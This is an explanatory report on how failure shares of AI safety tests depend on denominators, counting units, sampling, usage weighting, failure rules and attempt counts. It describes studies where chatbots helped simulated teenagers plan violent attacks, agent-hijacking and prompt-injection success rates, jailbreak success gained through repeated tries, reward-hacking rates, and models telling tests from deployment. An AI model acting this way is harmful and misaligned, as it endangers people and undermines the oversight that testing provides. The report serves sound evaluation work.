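# Base rates and denominators in reporting how many deployed AI systems fail safety tests

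## What a failure share measures, and what can move it

Companies, government institutes and campaign groups test AI systems such as chatbots for unsafe behaviour, and they often summarise the results as a failure share, which is the number of systems that fail a test divided by the number of systems counted. In October 2026, for example, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five AI models had failed a terrorism safety test. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reported that, in the same test, all but two of 134 models gave an attacker useful information. Both reports can be right, because they count different responses as failures.

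### Numerators, denominators and rates

In a failure share, the numerator is the number of failing systems and the denominator is the number of all the systems, including those that fail. Most of the vocabulary in *Measures of Risk*, a lesson for epidemiologists from the CDC, the US public health agency, also applies to failure shares. The lesson defines a proportion as a fraction whose numerator is a subset of its denominator, such as the 20 people who fell ill out of 130 at a picnic. A failure share is a proportion because the failing systems are a subset of all the systems.

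The denominator matters because counts from groups of different sizes can't be compared directly. Oregon State University's *Measures of Disease Frequency* gives the example of 1,000 flu cases in Ashland, New Hampshire, and 100,000 in New York City. The two populations differ so much in size that the counts alone don't show which outbreak is worse. Similarly, a report that 40 models failed is hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether 50 models or 5,000 were tested.

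Two mistakes with denominators are easy to make. One is to include things that could never appear in the numerator. The CDC's example is ovarian cancer, where the denominator should contain only women. Similarly, a program that only transcribes speech cannot give dangerous advice, so counting it in a test of dangerous advice adds a guaranteed pass. The other mistake is to count things in the numerator that are not in the denominator. The United States recorded 802 tuberculosis deaths and 15,075 new cases in 2002, but many of the people who died had presumably caught the disease years before, so the CDC calls 802 / 15,075 a ratio, not a proportion. Dividing the number of models found to fail this year by the number released this year has the same problem if some of the failing models are older.

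"Rate" is the loosest of these words. Some epidemiologists use it only for events per unit of time (such as 70 new breast cancer cases per 1,000 women per year), while others also use it for proportions. Writing on AI mostly follows the looser usage, so a "failure rate" of 44% is usually a proportion, with no unit of time. A base rate is how common failure is in a population before anyone has examined a particular system or response. If 20 of 100 chatbots fail, the base rate is 20%, which is the sensible first estimate of the chance that any one of them fails when nothing else is known about it.

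### What a safety test consists of

A test suite is a set of prompts or tasks with their settings and scoring. The tester sends each prompt to the system, sometimes more than once, and keeps the responses. A grader, either a person or another program, decides whether each response is a failure. A failure rule then converts these grades into a single pass or fail for the whole system.

*Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, from the Substack publication dpsorg, describes a benchmark of this kind. Its prompts imitate messages from someone vulnerable to radicalization, and an expert panel checks that they are realistic. A simulated user then talks with the chatbot, and the evaluators score each conversation against a rubric. Each score covers a conversation rather than a single reply, so even "per response" can mean different things in different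 tests.

A pass covers only what the tester thought to check. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% evaluate only risks their designers defined in advance. A system that passes may also still fail in ordinary use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, which makes testing before release less reliable.

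Developers do much of the testing themselves. *Guardrails Under Test*, a Homeland Security Newswire reprint of an article presenting a campaign group's own benchmark, complains that developers measure safety privately, against standards they set, and don't have to publish the results. The complaint comes from an interested party, but the gap in the public record is real. Governments also run tests. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with the major laboratories covering pre-release testing in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrates on frontier models that are likely to end up in high-stakes uses, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Academics and campaign groups run the remaining tests, each with a suite built around its own concern.

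Common testing standards are still limited. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". According to a summary by researchers at Princeton University, its draft guidance covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. A best-practice document by NAAIMES (2026), on the site of Singapore's AI safety institute, leaves out both the interpretation of results and red-team testing, which means deliberately probing a system for weaknesses. Testers will therefore often have to write their own rule for when a system has "failed".

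### Three figures that headlines mix up

A failure share counts systems. An attempt-level failure rate counts individual prompts, runs or attacks that end in failure, either for one system or pooled over several. An incident rate counts harms that happened, per unit of use.

| Figure | Above the line | Below the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure share | Systems that fail the test | Systems counted |
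| Attempt-level failure rate | Prompts or runs that end in a failure | Prompts or runs tried |
| Incident rate | Harms in actual use | Amount of use, such as conversations or miles driven |

A single study can yield more than one failure rate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. The failure share is therefore 80% if a chatbot fails by helping more than half the time. Under that rule, a chatbot that helped would-be attackers in 45% of its responses would pass. The same article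 also gives the share of responses in which individual chatbots helped, which was 100% for Perplexity and 97% for Meta AI.

A percentage of responses is easy to misread as a percentage of models. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 open models in September 2025. Jewish Insider's *ADL study finds leading AI models generate extremist content after antisemitic prompts* (2025) reports that the models gave specific details in 44% of cases when asked for synagogue addresses and nearby gun stores, and dangerous content 68% of the time in reply to a prompt about untraceable firearms. Both figures are shares of responses. A 44% rate could come from seven or eight of the 17 models answering nearly every time, or from all 17 answering a little under half the time, and these would call for quite different action from a buyer or a regulator. The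 article also reports a result that counts models, which is that none of the open models refused a prompt on an antisemitic trope about finance. It gives scores out of 100 as well, including 84 for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 57 for Google's Gemma-3. The score combines three measures and can't be converted into a percentage of responses or of models.

The same confusion can produce a false trend. In July 2026, the group behind the October terrorism test published its pilot, and Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* gave the result as around a third of responses across 27 models. A reader who compares "a third" in July with "three in five" in October could conclude that failure nearly doubled in three months, but the July figure is a share of responses and the October figure is a share of models.

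The failure share can differ widely from the pooled attempt-level failure rate. In a hypothetical test, ten systems each answer 100 prompts, and a system fails if it gives even one bad answer. If every system gives exactly one bad answer, the attempt-level rate is 1% (10 of 1,000 answers), but the failure share is 100%. If one system gives 100 bad answers and the other nine give none, both figures are 10%.

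Calculating an incident rate requires counts of both harmful events and conversations in ordinary use, which no safety test produces. For example, three harmful events in two million conversations (invented numbers again) make a rate of 1.5 per million. Testers choose their own prompts, mostly dangerous ones, so the mix of requests in a test is nothing like the mix in ordinary use. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions, and that benchmark designers often present these as probabilities of unsafe behaviour. Yu and colleagues prefer the terms "empirical rate" or "observed frequency", and they point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. Good data on actual harm would be more informative, but Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of misuse such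 as scams, fraud and blackmail are still limited, and a raw count of incidents has no denominator. Failure shares probably appeal to people partly because they are available.

### How the share moves while the systems stay the same

If 100 chatbots are in use and 20 of them fail a certain test, the failure share is 20%. All the numbers here are invented.

Now suppose people upload 100 altered copies of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Few people use the copies, 90 of which fail. The share becomes (20 + 90) / (100 + 100), or 55%.

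The original 100 could instead grow to 200 if a developer whose model family passes the test releases 100 variants of it in different sizes. If every variant passes, the share becomes 20 / 200, or 10%.

| Population | Failing | Counted | Failure share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original systems | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| With 100 altered copies | 110 | 200 | 55% |
| With 100 variants of a passing family | 20 | 200 | 10% |

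Adding 100 new chatbots to the original 100 raises the failure share from 20% to 55% if 90% of the new ones fail, and lowers it to 10% if none do. Because the two groups are the same size, the new share is the average of their base rates. A headline could report that the failure rate had nearly tripled in the first case or halved in the second, even though the original 100 chatbots behave exactly as before in both.

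The 55% figure is correct. Ninety more failing systems are in circulation, and someone who wants one can find it more easily. But the figure does not show that a typical user's chatbot has become more likely to fail, since hardly anyone uses the copies. It is also a poor guess about a particular system if we know which group the system belongs to. A better guess is 90% for an altered copy and still 20% for an original chatbot. The 10% figure deserves at least as much suspicion, because a developer can produce it by releasing near-duplicates without making any system safer.

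### Five causes of a change, and the order in which to check them

A failure share can move for five reasons, and several of them often act at once.

1. The systems themselves change. A developer strengthens a chatbot's refusals, or weakens them by accident in an update, and the same product gets a different verdict on the same test. Most readers assume that this is what a changed figure means.
2. The population counted changes, as in the example with the altered copies and the variants.
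3. The sample tested changes. CCDH took ten popular chatbots, the ADL mostly took open models, and AISI looks chiefly at the frontier, so their results would differ even with identical prompts. Luck matters too in small samples: a random draw of ten from the invented 100 chatbots would contain no failing system at all about one time in ten.
4. The test or its failure rule changes. Harder prompts, a stricter grader or a lower bar for failure can each raise the share overnight. The two headlines of October 2026 came from a single set of responses.
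5. The selection of published results changes. If the developers of 15 of the 20 failing chatbots keep their results private and everyone else publishes, the public record shows 5 failures among 85 systems, or about 6%.

Only a change in the systems themselves means that existing products have become safer or more dangerous, and that change is hard to detect until one has accounted for the other four causes. Someone computing or judging a failure share does best to define the population first, since every later number depends on what counts as one system and which systems are included, and then the failure rule. Once both are fixed, a comparison over time can separate the systems deployed at both dates from those that were added or withdrawn in between. If the test suite changed between the dates, the old and new suites need to be run on the same systems before their results are compared.

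Missing results come after that, because identifying them requires a list of the systems that should have results. The link to harm comes last. Establishing it requires knowing how much people use each system and for what, and a failure share doesn't include that information.

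## Choosing which systems to count and which to test

To report the share of deployed AI systems that fail a safety test, evaluators need a list of systems. They have to decide what counts as one system, where the list comes from and which systems on it to test. These decisions, made before any testing, can change the result by tens of percentage points.

### What counts as one system

The counting unit is whatever gets one entry in the denominator. There are at least six candidates.

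| Counting unit | What gets one entry | What the count misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model family | All the models a developer releases under one name, such as Gemini | Differences between the members |
| Dated version | One release, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro | Filters and instructions that a product adds around the model |
| Size variant | One of several sizes of the same release | How closely the sizes resemble each other |
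| Altered copy | A model that someone has retrained, compressed or stripped of its refusals | Whether anybody uses it |
| Product | What a user opens, such as the ChatGPT app | Which model is answering, which can change overnight |
| Agent | A model with instructions, tools and permission to act | How many agents share one model |

Suppose eleven developers each offer one model family (all numbers are invented). Ten of the families contain one model each, and those models all pass. The eleventh contains twelve versions and sizes, which all fail. The failure share is 1/11, or 9%, when counted by family, and 12/22, or 55%, when counted by version and size. Now suppose each developer also runs one chatbot app, and the eleventh developer's app has a filter that stops the model's dangerous answers. The failure share for apps is zero. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "x%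 of AI systems" can't tell whether the figure counts families, versions or apps.

Counting each family of models once avoids counting near-duplicates separately, but it requires a rule for families whose members get different verdicts. A tester could use the verdict of the newest or most widely used member, or could fail the family if any member fails. The "any member" rule makes larger families more likely to fail. If every model has an independent 10% chance of failing (another invented figure), a family of one has a 10% chance of failing and a family of twelve has a 72% chance.

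The difference between a model and a product causes the most trouble in practice. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) distinguishes three layers. The model has whatever safety its developer trained into it, and everything built on the model inherits that. The developer system is the same model when other companies' programs send it requests through an interface called an API, sometimes with filters on inputs and outputs. The consumer product is the application that ordinary people use. A pass or fail at one layer doesn't determine the result at the next.

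When Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, tested chatbots on misinformation, it couldn't tell which version of Gemini people were getting in the app or online, so it sampled Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro through the API. These count as three systems if a report counts versions, or one if it counts model families, and none of them may match what a Gemini user sees.

One company can also have several products. Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, an assessment of the search engine's AI features, treats AI Overviews and AI Mode as distinct from the Gemini chatbot, so a count by product gives Google at least three entries. Two studies can easily use different units for the same company without anyone noticing. CCDH tested the Meta AI app, while the ADL's index of six chatbots, as described in The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*,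 has an entry for Llama, a family of models. Comparing Meta's results across the two studies therefore means comparing an app with a model.

The problem is more extreme for platforms and agents. CCDH counted Character.AI as one of ten products, but the platform hosts many separate characters, including, as Futurism reported, some recognisable as real mass shooters. If each character were counted separately, they would far outnumber the other nine products. Similarly, a firm may run thousands of copies of one agent at once. It seems sensible to count each distinct configuration, meaning a particular model with particular instructions, tools and permissions, once, however many copies are running.

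The right unit depends on the decision the figure is meant to inform. A school picking a chatbot needs results for products. A software company that builds on an API needs results for dated versions, since its programs call a particular version. Someone studying altered copies of open-weight models has to count copies, but should also give the number of families.

### Where the list comes from

After fixing the unit, the tester needs a population frame, the list from which to take the systems. The longest lists are public repositories, and the largest is Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload a model for others to download. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, crawled the whole site on 28 February 2026 and found 2,669,509 public model repositories. Of these, 1,935,844 dated from before September 2025, and the other 734,000 or so had appeared in the six months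 since, at roughly 4,000 a day. A tester who had copied the list at the start of September and published at the end of February would have missed more than a quarter of the current entries.

Most of the entries get very little attention. Wu and colleagues discarded everything under 300 MiB because repositories without model files were often small. This removed half of the older entries. Of the 967,002 that remained, only 66,909 (7%) had two or more likes. Downloads are also concentrated, with 2,875 models accounting for 49.6% of all downloads from the site, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). For scale, 2,875 is about 0.15% of the 1.9 million older repositories in the later crawl. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) measures concentration by the links between models and the public apps and demos hosted on Hugging Face. Most models have no such link, and among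 those that do, the top 10% hold 79.8% of the links.

An unweighted failure share for models on Hugging Face almost entirely reflects models that hardly anyone uses. It may also count one model several times, because people often re-upload small, popular models in file formats that suit home computers. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open models, excludes these repackaged copies from its counts of derivatives. The site's metadata can help group related models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers two million models, ranks them by their number of "children", the models that other people have derived from them. The larger gap is that a public repository leaves out closed models, and therefore most of the best-known chatbots.

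A developer's API menu fills part of that gap by listing the versions other companies can currently call, often including closed ones. It doesn't show the filters in the consumer app or the copies people have already downloaded. Whether a model counts as deployed can also depend on which interface the tester checks. According to Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator*, Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, after a US senator complained in late 2025 that the model had made false criminal allegations, but kept it available to developers through the API.

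Official registers have an advantage because somebody is responsible for filling them in. US federal agencies keep inventories of how they use AI, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from the congressional audit office, found that the number of reported uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. But the inventories count uses rather than systems, so two agencies that use the same chatbot for different jobs would make two entries. An agency that uses it without reporting it would make none. The increase could therefore come from more use, better reporting or both. The inventories also don't cover AI use by private companies or households.

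The remaining kind of frame is a list of the most-used products. It is short enough to test completely and covers what most people encounter. It leaves out the many less-used altered copies, and whoever compiles it has to choose a cutoff for popularity.

### Convenience samples, random samples and strata

Many tests use a convenience sample, meaning the systems that are easiest to reach, perhaps because they are free, work in English or have been in the news. Such a test can be good evidence about the systems it includes, but it provides little evidence about others because nobody knows how the chosen systems differ from the rest. Testing more systems chosen the same way doesn't fix that.

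In a random sample, every system on the list has a known chance of selection, so the tester can calculate how far the sample's failure share is likely to be from the share in the whole list. On Hugging Face, however, a random draw of 100 repositories from the 1.9 million older ones would contain none of the 2,875 heavily downloaded models about 86% of the time. The draw would still give a valid estimate of the failure share among all the older repositories, but few people care about that population.

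Stratified sampling deals with this. The tester divides the list into groups, called strata, draws a random sample from each, and combines the results according to the size of each group:

failure share = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + …

Here W is a stratum's share of all the systems on the list, and p is the share of its sample that failed. Suppose a list has 1,000 widely used models and 99,000 that hardly anyone uses, and the tester draws 50 from each group (invented numbers). Ten of the widely used models fail (20%), and 30 of the others fail (60%). The estimate for the whole list is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 60% = 59.6%.

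Adding up the raw results and reporting 40 failures in 100 tests would be a mistake, because the 40% depends on the tester's decision to draw equal numbers from two very unequal groups. A different split would have given a different figure. The separate shares, 20% and 60%, are probably more useful than any combination of them, and a tester who uses strata should publish both.

### The test of ten popular chatbots

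CCDH and CNN tested ten of the most-used chatbots and published the results on 11 March 2026. *Killer Apps*, a copy of the key findings on the legal research blog beSpacific, lists the ten: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. Eight failed, and CCDH describes them as "regularly willing" to help plan violent attacks. According to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026), the researchers used the default free versions between 5 November and 11 December 2025. They posed as two fictional teenagers, one in the United States and one in Ireland, who first hinted at mental distress and then asked about targets and weapons.

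IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports 720 responses in total, or 72 per chatbot if the researchers divided them evenly. Only Claude and My AI refused more than half the time.

Not every report of the test kept the original denominator. *Eight in 10 popular AI chatbots would help teenagers plan violent attacks* (Desmarais, 2026) counts ten chatbots in its headline but says "eight of the nine" in its text, and its list of those tested omits ChatGPT. Eight of nine is 89%, but ChatGPT was one of the eight that failed, so leaving it out should have given seven of nine, or 78%.

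How much uncertainty is there in 8 out of 10? If CCDH had drawn its ten chatbots at random from a large population, the standard answer would be a 95% confidence interval. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples, contains every true share p that lies close enough to the observed share p̂:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p̂ = 0.8 and n = 10, the values that satisfy this run from about 49% to 94%. To check the lower end, put p = 0.49 on the right-hand side. The square root is 0.158, and 1.96 times that is 0.31, which is the distance from 0.49 to 0.80. (A cruder formula, with the observed 0.8 in place of p under the square root, gives 55% to 105%, and a failure share can't exceed 100%.)

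This interval doesn't apply to the CCDH test, though, because it measures the uncertainty from random sampling, and CCDH didn't choose chatbots at random. It set out to test the biggest ones, and to the extent that it succeeded, there are no untested popular chatbots for the sample to misrepresent. If there were really twelve popular chatbots and CCDH missed two, the share that failed among all twelve would be between 8/12 and 10/12, or 67% to 83%. The interval also doesn't make the result an estimate for AI systems in general, since testing ten famous consumer products doesn't show how often a million altered copies would fail.

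A better check is whether another reasonable list would have changed the figure. *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, a study across 15 countries, tested the free versions of eight chatbots. Seven of them are on CCDH's list, and the eighth is Grok, which CCDH left out. Six of the seven failed CCDH's test, so the share for all eight would be 75% if Grok had passed and 88% if it had failed. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) chose four of the most widely used chatbots for *Online Harms AI Audit*: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. Three of those four failed CCDH's test, which is again 75%. Most popular chatbots therefore failed whichever of these lists is used.

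The individual verdicts are a bigger concern. My AI refused in 54% of exchanges, according to SOFX, and CCDH's threshold was 50%. With 72 responses, a refusal rate of 54% has a Wilson interval of about 43% to 65%, so a rerun could plausibly have put My AI below the threshold and made the result 9 out of 10. Claude, at 68%, was further from the threshold. Wilson intervals are probably too narrow here, because they treat the 72 responses as independent, and answers within one scenario are likely to be similar.

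The companies had a different objection. Google and OpenAI pointed to newer models with better safety features, IBTimes UK reports. Google also said Gemini had since received stricter filters for content involving minors and violence, according to SOFX. Character.AI said it had restricted access for users under 18 in early 2026. These changes don't affect the result if the unit being counted is a dated version, because what those versions did in November and December 2025 hasn't changed. But if the unit is the product, the result may have been out of date when CCDH published it three months later.

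But a newer version isn't automatically safer. Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU website, reports that researchers asked two generations of ChatGPT the same questions about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. Harmful content appeared in 43% of GPT-4's responses and 53% of GPT-5's, although OpenAI had said that the newer version was safer. The companies' reply is therefore a good reason to run the test again, but not to change any of the eight verdicts to a pass.

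### Why related models count for less

The usual formulas for sampling error assume that each system's result is independent of the others. Models from one family share training data, methods and often most of their parameters, so they tend to pass or fail together. If five models in a family have failed, testing a sixth adds little information.

Statisticians express this with a within-family correlation, written ρ (rho), which is 0 if relatives are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they always get the same verdict. If n systems come in families of m members each, the number of independent systems that would carry the same information is

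effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In an invented example, 120 systems fall into 20 families of 6, with a correlation of 0.6 between results within a family. The divisor is 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4, so the 120 systems give about as much information as 30 independent ones. If half of them fail, the simple 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points, compared with about 9 if all 120 were independent. At that failure rate, a correlation of 0.6 means that a system has an 80% chance of failing (0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) if another system in its family has failed.

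Adding more variants of each family provides little extra information. With the same correlation, 20 families can never provide more information than about 33 independent systems (20 / 0.6), however many variants are tested. Spreading the same 120 tests over 40 families of 3 would provide as much information as about 55 independent systems. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore usually test more families and fewer variants of each.

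Testers have to estimate the correlation from data. If they have several systems from each family, they can check how much more often systems in the same family get the same result than unrelated systems do. Assuming a correlation of 1 would be too pessimistic. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* describes My AI as "just a ChatGPT wrapper", a product that passes users' messages to OpenAI's model, yet My AI passed CCDH's test and ChatGPT failed it. Snapchat's instructions or filters may explain the difference, or the two products may have run different versions of the model. My AI was also so close to the pass mark that the difference could have been chance.

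When a report covers a complete list of systems, there is no sampling error, so clustering can't increase it. Family size still affects the share, because a developer with twelve variants counts twelve times as much as a developer with one. Reporting the share by family alongside the share by system shows this effect.

### Weighting systems by how much people use them

A plain failure share gives a chatbot with a hundred million users the same influence as one with ten. The usage-weighted share replaces the equal entries with each system's share of all use:

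usage-weighted share = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each w is a system's usage weight, and the weights add up to 1. Each v is that system's verdict, 1 for a fail and 0 for a pass. In the stratified example above, if the 1,000 widely used models account for 95% of all use and failure is unrelated to use within each stratum, the usage-weighted share is about 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 60%, or 22%, compared with a plain share of 60%.

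When CCDH's ten chatbots are weighted by use, the share that failed is 100% minus the combined share of use held by Claude and My AI. It is above 80% if those two account for less than a fifth of all use. IBTimes UK cites a Pew survey in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI were among the most popular chatbots with American teenagers. All three failed, so weighting by teenagers' use would probably raise the figure above 80%.

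Usage weights are hard to get. Companies don't have to publish how many conversations their products handle, and for open-weight models the usual stand-in is downloads. *The ATOM Report* notes that bots, automated software tests and repeated downloads inflate download counts, especially for small models. It adds that the counts can also understate use, because a company may download a model once and serve it to many people, and because people also get models from other sites, such as ModelScope. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reduces the inflation by counting at most one download per user per day and dropping models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. *The ATOM Report* still finds that the other available usage data correlate strongly with downloads, so downloads may be good enough to separate heavily used models from neglected ones. Likes are a poor substitute for downloads. Wu and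 colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between the two, even among models with at least two likes.

Weighting by use also makes the figure depend on very few verdicts. If one chatbot has 60% of all use, its verdict alone moves the share by 60 points. If that chatbot is also close to the pass-fail threshold, as My AI was, the reported share could change by that much from one run to the next.

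People disagree about whether to weight systems by use, and the answer seems to depend on which harm they have in mind. The case for weighting by use is strong for accidents involving ordinary users. Suppose that every conversation with a failing system has the same small chance of causing harm, and that conversations with passing systems cause none. The expected number of harms is then that chance times the total number of conversations times the usage-weighted share of systems that fail. The plain share doesn't appear in the calculation. If someone in distress opens the chatbot already on their phone, their risk depends on that chatbot, and unsafe models that nobody has downloaded don't affect it.

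Deliberate misuse is different because the user chooses the system. A determined attacker who gets a refusal can try elsewhere, and will settle on the system with the weakest safeguards among those capable enough to help. Results from Steel and colleagues suggest this might be easy. They put the same request to four popular chatbots, and Claude refused every version while Gemini supplied harmful content. If nine out of ten equally capable chatbots become safe, an attacker can still use the tenth. Yet the plain share of unsafe chatbots can fall from 100% to 10%, and the usage-weighted share can fall to nearly zero if the tenth has few users.

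This argument has limits, because not everyone who means harm compares systems before choosing one. OpenAI confirmed that the attacker in the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada had discussed gun violence scenarios with ChatGPT, IBTimes UK reports, and SOFX describes Finnish court records in which a 16-year-old used ChatGPT for almost four months to research a stabbing attack. Both used one of the best-known AI products, and for people like them, the safeguards on popular chatbots may matter a good deal. Two cases can't show how common this is. They also aren't a fair sample, because a company can find an attacker's conversations in its own logs but has no record of what someone does with a downloaded model at home.

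The capability of the systems that fail also matters. A small model may fail a safety test by answering every dangerous question, yet answer too poorly to be much help, while an altered copy of a strong open-weight model may be a serious concern even if only a few people have it. For misuse by determined people, it would be more informative to report the most capable system that fails and the money, hardware and skill needed to run it. Halving the share of systems that fail, however that share is counted, does little to stop such people if the most capable one stays free and easy to find.

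## Deciding what counts as a failure

The rule for what counts as a failure can greatly change the share of systems that fail, as the two headlines about the October 2026 terrorism test showed. The number of attempts, the handling of refusals and the grader's accuracy can change that share just as much, but news reports mention them less often.

### Any failure, a cut-off or a weighted score

An any-failure rule fails a system that gives even one bad response. A cut-off rule allows some bad responses; CCDH set its cut-off at half. A severity-weighted rule scores each bad response by how harmful it is and fails a system whose total reaches a limit.

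Suppose three systems each answer 100 prompts. System A gives ten mildly harmful answers, System B gives one answer that would seriously help an attacker, and System C gives no harmful answers.

| Failure rule | System A | System B | System C | Failure share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any failure | Fail | Fail | Pass | 67% |
| More than five failures | Fail | Pass | Pass | 33% |
| 15 points or more (1 for a mild failure, 20 for a serious one) | Pass | Fail | Pass | 33% |

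The cut-off rule and the weighted rule give the same share of failing systems, but they fail different ones. The point values are also a judgement. If a serious failure counted for 10 points instead of 20, no system would fail under the weighted rule.

Some testers don't count minor failures. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, which uses 1,000 prompts designed to trigger harmful responses, ranks models only by "high harm" violations. Scale AI acknowledges that companies will define harm differently depending on what their product is for.

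Another option is to publish the result for each task and let readers apply their own weights. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* makes a good case for this. In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a website. CAISI tried to hijack an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet into doing five different tasks, and succeeded 57% of the time on average. The tasks ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom, and the average gives these two equal weight. The theft had a low success rate, but CAISI argues that it still deserves attention because the damage would be much greater.

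The result of a cut-off rule can depend heavily on where the cut-off is. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes rates instead of verdicts in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, so readers must choose their own cut-off. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, or exploiting a loophole to score well without really doing the task. iAfrica reports the rates of five models: 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

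| A model fails if its reward-hacking rate is | Models that fail | Failure share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above zero | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| Above 1% | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Above 5% | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Above 60% | 1 of 5 | 20% |

Any cut-off between 5% and 50% gives the same answer here, but that probably wouldn't hold for the full ranking. News reports tend to name the best and worst performers, leaving out models in the middle whose rates would fall in that gap. A tester who has all the rates should calculate the share at several cut-offs and publish all the results. If the share changes a great deal, a single headline figure mostly reflects the choice of cut-off.

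### How the number of attempts changes the verdict

Under an any-failure rule, a longer test fails more systems even if they all behave the same. Let p be the chance that a system fails on one prompt, and let k be the number of prompts. The chance of a safe response is 1 − p. If the prompts are independent, the chance that all k responses are safe is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

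The table shows the result for three invented values of p.

| Failure rate per prompt | 50 prompts | 200 prompts | 600 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% | 45% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 63% | 95% |
| 2% | 64% | 98% | Almost 100% |

If every system has a 0.5% chance of failing each prompt, and a single failed prompt counts as failing the suite, about 63% of systems will fail a 200-prompt suite and about 95% will fail a 600-prompt suite. A tester who triples the length of the suite between two editions could therefore report a large rise in unsafe AI even though the systems and their attempt-level failure rate had not changed.

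The formula assumes that every system has the same p. If p varies between systems, the share that fail at least once is lower. Suppose half the systems never fail and the other half fail on 1% of prompts, so the average is still 0.5%. On 200 prompts, the share is half of 87%, or about 43%, and it can't exceed 50% however many prompts are used.

The same thing happens within a single system when some attacks are much easier to block than others. CAISI repeated its five hijacking attacks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, the result would have been practically 100%. It would be exactly 80% if, for example, four attacks always worked eventually and the fifth never did.

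Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 show a similar pattern over more attempts. VentureBeat reports that prompt injection against the model in a system with a graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts. The formula is therefore best used to show how strongly a result depends on k, and testers who want the rate for 200 attempts should measure it directly because the formula predicts it poorly.

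Published comparisons often don't account for k at all. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a study of two jailbreaking methods, which are ways of getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established one, both against Llama 2 13B Chat. But the established method got one try at each harmful request, while the new method got 392 (8 responses under each of 49 settings), and the researchers judged the most promising of them. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. They liken the comparison to a medical trial that compares two-year survival with one treatment to three-year survival with another.

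Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much repetition could achieve by itself. A separate evaluation had compared 17 jailbreaking methods, giving each about 50 tries per request, with a baseline of sending the plain request once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline succeeded 31% of the time and the best method 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each, with the model set to give more varied responses, and got at least one compliant response for 83% of them. Their grader wasn't identical to the original one, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. Even so, most of the best method's apparent advantage seems to come from the number of tries.

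Another of their experiments shows why the single-try success rate can't substitute for the rate over repeated tries. They varied the sampling settings that control how random the model's responses are. The single-try rate stayed at around 20% across most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose as the responses became more random. Greater randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on a given try, but it also moved more of them from almost no chance of success to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries.

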